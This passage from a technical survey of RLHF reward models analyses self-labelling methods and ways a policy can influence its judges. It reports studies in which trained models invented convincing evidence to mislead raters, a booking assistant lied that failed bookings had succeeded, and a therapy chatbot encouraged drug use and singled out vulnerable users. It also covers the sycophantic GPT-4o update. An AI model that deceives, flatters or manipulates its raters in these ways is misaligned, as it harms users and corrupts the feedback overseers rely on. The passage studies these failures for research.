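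| 0 | 0.20 | 45% | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 34% | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 16% | 0.17 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 9% | 0.10 | 1.70 |

The training loss falls at every step, but the reward model gets worse at predicting the judge's choices, for which the lowest possible average loss is 0.61. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal reference probabilities, the initial error makes the worse response about 7 times as likely as the better one, and after five steps about 18 million times as likely. The problem also occurs when the reward model starts with the right order. If the judge had preferred the first response 70% of the time, the reward gap would have passed its correct value on the second step and kept growing.

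The widening comes entirely from how the label is chosen. If the developer instead sampled the winner from the reward model's predicted probabilities, the updates in the two directions would cancel on average.

Self-labelling can still help on other pairs. If most of the labels are right, the network may use the clear cases to learn a feature that also ranks unclear ones correctly. Developers can make the labels more reliable by sampling several responses and keeping only those with the highest and lowest scores. Suppose true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed across responses, with equal variance. The reward model then orders a random pair correctly 75% of the time, and the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses about 96% of the time.

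That advantage shrinks as training makes the responses more alike. If the variance in true quality falls to a tenth of the variance in error, only about 73% of the top-and-bottom pairs are in the right order. The independence assumption also becomes less plausible, because training has pushed the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates.

### Policy hidden states as inputs to the reward

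*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines self-labels with features from the policy. Its method, R2M, is meant to keep the reward model up to date without new judgements or retraining the whole network.

A language model represents each token by a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it recomputes at each layer. An ordinary reward model reads only the text, and a small scoring head turns its final hidden state into a reward. R2M also gives the reward model the policy's last-layer hidden states, saved while the policy generates a response. An attention module uses them to update the reward model's final state, and the scoring head receives a weighted mixture of the original and updated states. The weight on the original state starts at 1 and falls on a cosine schedule to a floor of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the policy.

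One training step on chat prompts works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight responses to each of 64 prompts, and the reward model scores them using the text and the saved hidden states.
2. The policy trains on those scores with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average of the others for the same prompt.
3. The method collects fresh hidden states from the updated policy.
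4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt become a winner and a loser, and the reward model trains on these pairs. Only the attention module and the scoring head change.

Hidden states might help a reward model because they differ between good and bad responses. Huang and colleagues sorted responses by hand into normal ones and ones that exploited the reward model, eight of each per prompt. The average similarity of hidden states was 0.75 among normal responses and 0.67 among exploitative ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups. A reward model with access to these states could therefore separate the groups more easily. It would still need a judgement about which group to score lower, and R2M takes that judgement from the reward model's own earlier scores.

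They also prove that the hidden states lower an upper bound on the reward error. The bound's first term is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ measures how closely the combined features match the ideal features for the responses that people truly prefer. The theorem requires $\gamma$ to be above zero, so it shows that features aligned with human preferences lower the bound, but not whether training on self-labels produces such features. Lowering the upper bound also doesn't guarantee a lower error.

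### The entropy term

Late in training, the responses to a prompt become similar and the reward model gives them nearly equal scores. Huang and colleagues add a loss term to counteract this. For $K$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_K$, it is the entropy

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j\log p_j, \qquad p = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}\right)$$

and training minimises it, with a weight of 0.3 against 0.7 for the comparison loss. They describe the term as enlarging the gaps between rewards. But dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change of scale, so multiplying all the rewards by ten leaves the term exactly as it was. What it can change is their pattern. With eight responses, the entropy is lowest when one reward stands far above seven equal ones, where it is about 1.06, compared with 2.08 for a uniform distribution. The overall widening must come from the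 comparison loss on self-labelled pairs.

The entropy term doesn't use any judgements. Huang and colleagues argue that the term won't create artificial distinctions between two equally good responses, because random errors favour each one equally often and their effects average out. This argument holds when errors are independent from one response to the next. But a reward model that consistently overrates long answers will score the longer response higher every time, and the entropy term will help the model single it out.

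### What the R2M ablations separate

Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on chat prompts and measured its win rate, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare its summaries with those in the dataset.

| Reward used with RLOO | Chat win rate | Summary win rate |
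|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Self-labelling without policy features | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Policy features without training on them | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| Noise in place of policy features | 25.4% | not reported |
| R2M without the comparison loss | 31.5% | not reported |
| R2M without the entropy term | 32.3% | not reported |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The full method gained about 6 points on both tasks. A smaller policy, Qwen2.5 3B, gained 2.9 points on chat. GRPO, another algorithm that compares responses in groups, produced similar gains.

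Self-labelling alone raised the chat win rate by 2.6 points and lowered the summary win rate by 8.4. Huang and colleagues nevertheless write that it surpassed ordinary reinforcement learning. Adding policy features to self-labelling gained a further 3.5 points on chat and 14.7 on summaries. The features are therefore more likely than the self-labels to explain the success on summaries, but adding them also changes the training. Self-labelling alone trains only the scoring head, using scores saved before the policy update, while the version with features also trains a whole attention module and uses scores recomputed after the update.

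The row with untrained features provides little evidence about the features, because the new attention module has not yet learned what to extract from them. It adds an essentially arbitrary signal to the reward, so it performs about as badly as noise. The noise row is more useful because it suggests that extra parameters alone don't produce the chat gain.

R2M's central claim is that the reward model benefits from following the policy in real time, but the experiments don't isolate that effect. A direct test would give the reward model hidden states from a frozen copy of the starting policy instead of the current policy. If the gains remained, they would come from adding a second language model's representation of the text, and following the policy in real time would be unnecessary.

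Reward scale may also contribute. Self-labelling widens the gaps between rewards, and because RLOO doesn't normalise rewards, doubling every gap has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. R2M's policies did move further from the reference policy than those trained with the frozen reward model, but none of the baselines was RLOO with a weaker penalty. Reward scale can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO usually divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which removes the effect of scale.

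R2M's accuracy on 1,024 held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback rose from 72.3% for the original reward model to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy. These rises are unlikely to be random variation, and this result is the hardest to reconcile with the information argument. But the policy is a separately trained language model, and its hidden states add what it learned about good answers. Two models combined often predict better than either alone. The argument allows this, because the added knowledge comes from $M$. The test also used responses from the dataset rather than outputs from the latest policy, and self-labelling is most likely to go wrong on the latter.

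### Matching judged and unjudged responses

A less drastic approach leaves the labels unchanged and uses unjudged responses only to shape the reward model's internal representation. According to Huang and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) does this by giving the reward model an extra training phase with an unsupervised term based on mutual information, to counter the change in the policy's outputs.

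Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, developed a related method, DIAL, for transferring a reward model from a domain with labelled comparisons to one without any. The network has two output heads. The reward head learns from the comparisons. The critic head learns to distinguish the internal representations of labelled texts from those of unlabelled texts, and estimates the earth mover's distance between the two sets. The rest of the network learns to make the two sets indistinguishable. If it succeeds, whatever the reward model learned about quality in the first domain should carry over to the second.

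The theory behind DIAL bounds the error on the unlabelled domain:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} \le \epsilon_{\text{source}} + \frac{K}{2}\,W_1(\text{source}, \text{target})$$

where $K$ limits how fast the reward can change with its input. In the theorem, $W_1$ is the distance between the texts themselves, which training can't change. DIAL reduces the distance between their representations, and that doesn't guarantee that good responses in one domain end up next to good responses in the other.

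The gains varied with the task. Average accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0% with ten labelled examples from a safety dataset and 130,000 unlabelled ones. It rose from 62.1% to 66.1% for preferences learned in English and tested in Korean, Thai and Chinese. When a reward model trained on fragments of arguments scored whole student essays, its correlation with the human scores rose from 0.52 to 0.58, whereas training on labelled essays gave 0.86.

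In the most successful of these tests, the two sets had nearly the same mix of good and bad responses, because one was a translation or a larger sample of the other. Training a policy, however, is meant to change that mix. Suppose half of the judged responses are good, and the policy has improved until 90% of its outputs are good. To make the two sets indistinguishable, the network has to represent half of the policy's outputs like the bad judged responses. At most 10% of the outputs are actually bad, so at least 40% of the outputs are good responses that the reward head would score as bad. None of the four applications that Wu and Choudhury tested includes a policy's outputs during training, so they don't show how serious this problem would be in RLHF.

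### A model that rewards its own confidence

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues trained a language model on its own preferences among candidate responses it had written. The updated model then wrote and judged the responses for the next round. The instructions for judging stayed the same, but the model that interpreted them changed in every round. Later work reported gains with variations on this method, including for models that process images.

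Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer what they call the first rigorous guarantees for such systems. They analyse a simplified version in which the model doesn't judge its responses in words. Its reward for a response is the log of the probability that it already gives to that response:

$$r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

Each round uses the latest policy as the new reference. With the KL penalty weighted by $\beta$ as before, the formula for the optimal policy gives

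$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\,e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

So each round raises all the probabilities to a power and rescales them, regardless of the judge's preferences. At $\beta = 1$ it squares them. If the policy starts with 40% on one answer and 30% on each of two others, the first answer's share rises to 47%, 61%, 83% and 98% over the next four rounds.

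Whether this helps depends on how often the most probable answer is right. Suppose it is right on 70% of prompts, with the same starting probabilities on each. The policy's average accuracy then rises from 37% to about 69% after four rounds, entirely because of knowledge it already had. On the other 30% of prompts, the correct answer's probability falls from 30% to about 1%. The overall improvement would fit the results that Fu and colleagues cite, in which such rewards outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks.

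Their main theorem limits the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its own top response a probability of at most $1-\delta$. After $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each, and up to constants and logarithmic factors, that share is no larger than

$$\frac{c^{-1/2} + \sqrt{\kappa_0\,q^{\,T-1}}}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}$$

Here $\kappa_0$ is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the starting policy's probability for its top response. It is large when the starting policy gives its top responses low probability. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any of the policies gives to its top response on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up. The theorem assumes that $c$ and $\gamma$ stay above zero in every round and that the model can represent the exact optimum.

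The bound does not involve a judge's approval, so a policy that gives 99% probability to a terrible answer on every prompt counts as a success. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference", but they also present the result as an explanation of how alignment improves. It can explain that only if the policy's top response is already the one people prefer.

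The theorem also gives limited support to iteration, because extra rounds can at most halve the bound. Fu and colleagues emphasise that the term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so that a poor starting policy soon stops mattering. But $c$ is a minimum over all rounds including the start, so $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$, and the term that shrinks is never larger than the term that remains. A low-confidence starting policy continues to affect the bound through $c$.

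For long responses, $c$ is tiny. If a policy gives 90% probability to each of the 100 tokens in its top response, the whole response has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, and $1/\sqrt{c}$ is at least 194. With 10,000 samples per round, the bound is then at least $1.9/(\gamma\delta)$. The runner-up often differs from the top response by one word, so $\gamma$ will usually be small. The bound will then exceed 1 and give no information.

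### How strong an outside anchor has to be

Self-labels are less dangerous when some of the training signal comes from outside the loop. Suppose the reward model's own label gets a fraction $\lambda$ of the weight on a pair and the judge's choices get the rest. In the earlier example, the judge prefers the second response 70% of the time, but the reward model initially scores the first higher. As long as it does, the first response gets a share $0.3(1-\lambda) + \lambda$ of the weighted labels.

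If $\lambda = 0.2$, this share is 44%. The gap changes sign and settles at −1.15, which ranks the two responses correctly but is larger in size than the correct value of −0.85. If $\lambda = 0.4$, the share is 58% and the gap settles at +0.32, so the error persists however many times the judge compares that pair. The error is corrected only if $\lambda$ is below $(p - \tfrac12)/p$, where $p$ is how often the judge prefers the better response. This threshold is 29% for $p = 0.7$ and only 9% for $p = 0.55$, so $\lambda$ must be much smaller when the preference is close than when it is clear.

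An anchor also has to measure what the reward is meant to capture. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) introduced PRIME, which learns rewards for the individual steps of a solution from the policy's attempts and labels of their outcomes, without separate annotation of the steps. Like DPO, PRIME uses a reward implied by a model's own probabilities. For a mathematics problem, a program can check the final answer, and its result for a given answer doesn't depend on the policy. But if a correct solution has ten steps, the outcome label doesn't show which of them mattered, so the rewards for individual steps still depend on the models' probabilities. Checking the answer also doesn't show whether a judge would find the explanation clear.

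Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, use a similar anchor for agents that act over many steps. Before each action, the agent writes a short assessment of its progress and uses it to choose the action. Training converts positive, neutral and negative assessments into rewards of +0.1, 0 and −0.1 and adds them to an outside reward, typically 1 for completing the task and 0 for failing.

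Rewards from self-assessment can easily outweigh the outside reward. An agent that fails after 30 steps but rates every step positively would receive 3, while one that succeeds but rates every step neutral would receive 1. Wang and colleagues recognise that early self-assessments are unreliable and that keeping them as rewards would bias the final policy. So they give the assessments no weight as rewards for the first 40 training steps, raise the weight to 1 by step 50, hold it there until step 70, and lower it to 0 by step 80, leaving only the outside reward.

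The experiments distinguish between using assessments as advice and using them as rewards. The table gives success rates for Qwen3 4B on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and online shopping (WebShop).

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reward only | 86.7% | 59.3% | 71.9% |
| Assessments as advice | 91.4% | 62.6% | 77.3% |
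| Assessments as advice and rewards | 96.9% | 65.0% | 78.1% |

Writing the assessments before acting, which doesn't change the reward, accounted for between about half and nearly all of the gain. The self-generated rewards added between 0.8 and 5.5 points. Since the environments determine success, an agent couldn't have achieved these gains merely by learning to assess itself more favourably.

### A frozen scorer and a rubric that changes

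Tasks without checkable answers need a different anchor. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) keeps a small language model, Qwen3 1.7B, frozen outside the loop. A larger model, Qwen3 8B, answers questions and writes a rubric, a short list of weighted criteria for a good answer, for each question. The frozen model grades the answers against the rubric.

Training alternates between the policy and the rubric writer every 50 steps. The policy is trained to get high grades, while the rubric writer is trained to write rubrics that lead the scorer to grade a preferred answer well above a dispreferred one. Both answers come from the model itself. In temporal contrast, the main method for making pairs, the preferred answer comes from the current policy and the dispreferred one from the policy 20 to 100 steps earlier.

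The label "newer is better" depends only on when the policy wrote an answer, so it is correct only if the policy is improving. If the policy drifts towards longer answers, a rubric that rewards length will separate new answers from old ones very well. The rubric writer is then trained to reward length, and the policy writes even longer answers. The frozen scorer keeps the way each criterion is applied constant, but it doesn't prevent this loop because the model in training still supplies the criteria.

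Li and colleagues also tried two other kinds of preference pair. In one, the model guesses which question an answer responds to, then answers the guessed question. This new answer becomes the rejected one, so a useful rubric has to check relevance. In the other, the model writes the preferred answer while seeing the rubric. The policy averaged 68.6% on twelve benchmarks when trained on either kind alone, 69.3% with temporal contrast, and 67.8% with all three combined.

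The trained model's rubrics draw out knowledge the base model already had. For a problem asking for the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the base model wrote five generic criteria, such as applying the perimeter formula correctly, while the trained model put 80% of the weight on whether the answer was 144. A small scorer can check a final answer far more reliably than it can follow a proof. Criteria that contain a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3% of the total. But if the rubric writer gets the problem wrong, the scorer will reward every response that makes the same mistake.

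The co-trained policy averaged 69.3%, compared with 66.7% for a policy trained on rubrics from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and 67.5% for one trained on rubrics from the untrained Qwen3 8B. HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, accounts for 2.3 points of its 2.6-point lead over the policy trained on GPT-4.1's rubrics. On AlpacaEval, the benchmark closest to a judge's preferences, the co-trained policy had a win rate of 42.2%, lower than with rubrics from GPT-4.1 (45.5%) or the untrained model (45.9%). The main comparison doesn't include Qwen3 8B's scores before training, so it can't show how much the loop improved the policy overall.

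Changing the frozen scorer had little effect on the policy. Increasing the scorer's size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters raised the rubrics' accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 22% to 68%, but the policy's average benchmark score stayed between 66.5% and 69.3%, with no clear trend. Li and colleagues conclude that the content of the rubrics matters more than the scorer's ability. Alternatively, scores on these benchmarks, most of which test mathematics, programming and factual knowledge, may depend only weakly on the reward's accuracy.

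A separate scalar reward model scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2 but produced the worst policy, at 59.7%. Li and colleagues attribute this to overoptimisation, and the result agrees with the earlier findings that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a useful training signal. It doesn't show that a reward must change with the policy to avoid the problem, because a policy reached 68.3% when the rubric writer was trained first and then frozen during policy training.

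The best evidence that the rubrics reflect human standards comes from questions outside the training data. Li and colleagues ranked pairs of long answers using criteria written by experts, then checked how often the model's rubrics gave the same ranking. On health questions, the trained model's rubrics agreed 58.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the untrained model's. On research questions, the figures were 59.3% and 57.2%. Chance agreement would be 50%. The loop brought the rubrics somewhat closer to the experts' judgements without using any of those judgements in training, although detecting the improvement required the experts' criteria.

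## When the policy can change the judge's answers

Outside judgements tie a reward model to what people want only if the policy can't change those judgements. But judges read what the policy writes. A persuasive answer can leave a judge believing something false, and a flattering one can win approval that the judge would take back a day later. A clear answer can teach the judge to recognise good work. In all these cases, the policy has affected the judgements that the next reward model will learn from.

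### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. In its running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and takes the answer as final. Succeeding as a banker is easier, so the child will get a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor".

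Let $h$ be a complete history, meaning everything the agent did and observed. A learning process turns the history into a probability $P(R \mid h)$ for each possible reward function $R$, and so into an average reward function $e(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R$. The process is unriggable if

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, both at the outset and from any point partway through. Otherwise it is riggable.

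Being uninfluenceable is a stricter condition. Let $\mu$ be the environment, which determines what the agent will observe after each action. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule $\eta(R \mid \mu)$ says how likely each reward function is to be the right one in each environment, and the history serves only as evidence about the environment:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu \eta(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

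For any policy, averaging $P(\mu \mid h)$ over the histories it might produce gives back the agent's prior belief $P(\mu)$. No policy can shift the expected result, so every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

Whether the child's process has these properties depends on what she believes about her parents. $R_B$ and $R_D$ are the banker's and doctor's reward functions.

| The child's prior belief | Expected reward function if she asks her mother | If she asks her father | The process is |
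|---|---|---|---|
| Both would give the same answer, equally likely to be either | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | unriggable but influenceable |
| Her mother will say "banker", her father "doctor" | $R_B$ | $R_D$ | riggable |

If the parents agree, there is a fact about the family that settles the right career, and asking either parent reveals it.

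If all four pairs of answers are equally likely, no such fact can exist. In one possible family, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Hearing "banker" from her mother makes the child certain, although her father might disagree, so banking must be the right career in this family. By the same reasoning, hearing "doctor" from her father means that medicine must be the right career, which contradicts the first conclusion.

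If the child knows that her parents will disagree, she can choose her career by choosing which parent to ask, and she asks her mother. She would do so even if asking her mother lowered her reward by 1 point under either reward function, because she would still get 9 as a banker, compared with 1 as a doctor if she asked her father. Yet asking her father scores higher under both reward functions, by 10 to 9 under the banker's and 1 to 0 under the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse under every reward function it might learn. With any riggable process, the agent will make such a choice under some relabelling of the reward functions.

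### A fixed average is not enough

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can flip a switch that swaps the two rewards but not the sides. Whether or not it flips the switch, the agent has a 50% chance of each reward function, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that flips the switch earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

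The average reward function stays the same, but the correlation between the reward function and the agent's situation reverses. A chatbot could do something similar if half its judges cared about accuracy and half about friendliness. It could win more approval without changing the average standard by steering the judges who care about friendliness towards subjects it knows little about.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments gives the same average reward function after every history, and so the same best behaviour. But the equivalent process can be strange. For the child who thinks all four pairs of answers equally likely, one version assigns the reward $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ to families where both parents would say "banker", and an equal mixture of the two rewards to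 families where they would disagree. Averaging these gives $R_B$ whenever her mother says "banker", as the equivalence requires, but the first reward puts a negative weight on medicine, so it isn't a plausible description of the career she should pursue.

### Asking what the answer would have been

The remedy that Armstrong and colleagues propose makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The developer picks a default policy $\pi_0$ and defines the right reward as the one that the process would have learned if the agent had followed it:

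$$\eta_{\pi_0}(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\,P(R \mid h)$$

They compare this to an envelope that will contain the agent's instructions in an hour. If the agent is told to follow whatever the envelope contains, it can write its own instructions. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to follow what the envelope would have contained if the agent had never been switched on.

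They tested the remedy in a small grid. Walking north from the start leads to money, worth 10 to a banker, and walking south leads to a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one square away and the mother two, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that hasn't asked anyone gives the two careers equal weight. The default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer counted as correct. Each set-up had 1,000 training runs.

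| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent, by its own reckoning | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the parents disagree, the ordinary agent walks to its mother for an answer it could already predict, while the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. When both would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoids asking, because it can value the money at half of 10 until it hears the answer. When all four pairs of answers are equally likely, it asks its father because he is closer, and goes wrong whenever the mother would have disagreed. The results show how much manipulation hurts performance once someone has chosen a default, but not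 how to choose the default.

### A judge in place of the parents

A policy's effect on a reward model depends on whether it chooses what the judge is asked or changes the judge's answers. Suppose a learner thinks a judge is equally likely to rate clarifying questions 1 above guesses or 1 below. One comparison moves the probability that the judge rates clarifying questions higher to 73% if the clarifying question wins and to 27% if the guess wins. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected probability is still 50%, the same as if the policy had never shown the pair. A policy that only chooses which pairs to show can therefore control how much the learner finds out, but not which way the learner's beliefs move.

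Now suppose the policy adds an invented statistic to its guesses, which makes them win 90% of the time whatever the judge values. A learner that takes the choices at face value has an expected probability of about 32%, so the policy has rigged the process. A learner that accounted for the statistic's effect would ignore the choice and stay at 50%. So when the policy changes only what the judge believes, a better model of the judge can in principle correct for this.

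A more accurate reward model won't help if the policy changes what the judge wants. For example, after months of seeing the policy make confident guesses, the judge might come to find clarifying questions tiresome. A reward model that perfectly tracked the judge's current preferences would learn this new preference correctly, but the policy would still have determined the result.

Letting the policy choose which pairs the judge compares is harmless only under the conditions that make the fitted reward independent of the sampling policy. An ordinary fit returns a single best reward instead of weighing all the possible ones, so with few comparisons it can be biased in a direction that depends on which pairs the judge saw. And if the reward model is misspecified, as with the judge whose preferences among A, B and C are cyclic, a policy could manipulate the fitted reward just by choosing the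 pairs.

If the counterfactual remedy uses the reference policy as its default, the right reward is the one that the judge's comparisons of the reference policy's outputs would produce. In practice, that is the familiar frozen reward model, which the policy can't influence but new comparisons can't correct either. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that this conflict is general, since a process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable".

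### Influence without planning

Armstrong's agents know how their actions will affect their reward, and they plan with that in mind. In ordinary RLHF, by contrast, the reward stays fixed while the policy trains. In round $t$, the policy maximises the current reward $r_t$ minus the KL penalty, and nothing in this objective depends on the next reward, $r_{t+1}$. The policy therefore gets no credit for a low-scoring answer that would make the next reward model more lenient. This is a sound argument that the training signal does not teach the policy to steer the next reward model deliberately.

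But a policy can come to influence its judges without looking ahead. Suppose 1% of answers contain an invented statistic, which makes them no better but lets them win 60% of comparisons with otherwise equal answers. The fitted reward for including one is about 0.41. At $\beta = 0.1$, the next policy includes invented statistics in 37% of its answers. If that policy becomes the new reference and the judges react as before, another round raises the share to 97%.

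Most of this increase would also happen with a frozen reward model and enough optimisation. Further rounds of judging refine the policy's influence on the judges. Once nearly every answer contains a statistic, the judges compare more convincing invented statistics with less convincing ones, and the refitted reward model learns which kinds work best. New comparisons correct for the tricks that judges notice, and judges may learn to distrust statistics altogether, but the tricks they miss survive.

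Developers can add another selection step by testing several versions of a policy and releasing the one people like best. Krueger and colleagues' experiments on auto-induced distributional shift showed that selection among learners can favour those that affect future data, even when the training objective leaves out that effect.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that shortening the policy's horizon doesn't remove the incentive to influence the judge. A system that optimises one step at a time can't learn manipulation that takes ten steps, and it won't give up reward now to make the user easier to please later. It will still learn clickbait, which gets the click immediately but loses the reader's trust later. A system with a longer horizon would take the lost trust into account and might avoid clickbait, but it could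 learn slower forms of influence. RLHF that scores one response at a time is therefore most exposed to influence that works within a single response.

### Raters who approved wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this kind of influence on real people. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could measure approval separately from correctness. In one, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the other, a second model wrote a program for a difficult coding problem. Both models had about 7 billion parameters.

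The reading task used two policies, each trained on a different reward model. One reward model was fitted to human evaluations of similar arguments, and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward was whether the code passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study showed that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

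The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. They evaluated answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which policy had written each output, and earned more for correct decisions. They had three minutes per reading question and ten minutes per program.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
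|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific evaluations | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The approval rates for wrong outputs cover only questions that both policies got wrong, so the increase isn't due to a different mix of questions. The judges didn't try less hard, either. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and tested them slightly more.

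After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its incorrect programs could pass all of the judges' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the policies misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were responsible.

This experiment covers only half of the loop, because nobody fitted a new reward model to the judges' answers. Judges were wrong about 42.9% of the reading outputs before the policy was trained on task-specific evaluations and 58.5% afterwards. Random guessing would have been wrong half the time, though judges could also say they were unsure, which counted as disagreeing with the policy. A developer who collected new judgements to repair the reward model would therefore have had worse evidence than before.

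It also shows that the policy can corrupt the evidence without changing the judge's standards. The judges might have judged any one output the same way before and after RLHF, but more outputs exploited their weaknesses afterward. Repeating old pairs to look for drift would therefore have found nothing, but checking a sample of verdicts with much more time, or against known answers, would have revealed the errors.

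### Training on users' approval

Users may be easier to influence than paid judges because the policy can learn about them from the conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied repeated rounds of training on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the latest policy talked to users played by other language models, which gave thumbs up or thumbs down. The policy then trained directly on these ratings, with no separate reward model. Most experiments started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose earlier safety training made it behave well in nearly all of the test conversations.

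Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. A booking assistant learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when its software had failed, because users couldn't see the failure and rated the lie highly. A therapy chatbot encouraged users who wanted to use drugs to do so. Another setting came closer to letting the policy change the judge. Users asked the chatbot whether to try something harmful, and their later ratings depended on whether they had done it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic.

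When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to identify them from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not change, and an average over all users would also have hidden the problem.

Mixing in safety data did little to make the therapy chatbot safer, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but it led the booking assistant to talk users out of making bookings instead of lying about them.

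Williams and colleagues created the vulnerable users by instructing a language model to reward bad advice. The experiments therefore show that training can find such users if they exist, but not how many real users would reward bad advice. The researchers point out that targeting individual paid judges is harder because the policy usually has no information about who will judge its answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

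OpenAI gave a rare account of user feedback going wrong in a deployed product. In late April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, copied in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback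 and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Users' approval also affected the decision to release the model. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy before release and relied on the positive results. Because users' approval had already been used in training, neither use was an independent check on the other.

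The GPT-4o sycophancy episode is good evidence that user approval can enter a reward and plausibly push a policy towards pleasing users, but it is weaker evidence for a feedback loop. A loop would require OpenAI to train again on users' ratings of the sycophantic version, and its account doesn't report that. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood the update to be the first to include a reward based on user ratings, which would mean there was no earlier round of the loop. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no test that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which included new ways of using memory and fresher data.

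OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests looked good. Those steps address the release decision, but they don't make the ratings a better measure of what users would want on reflection.

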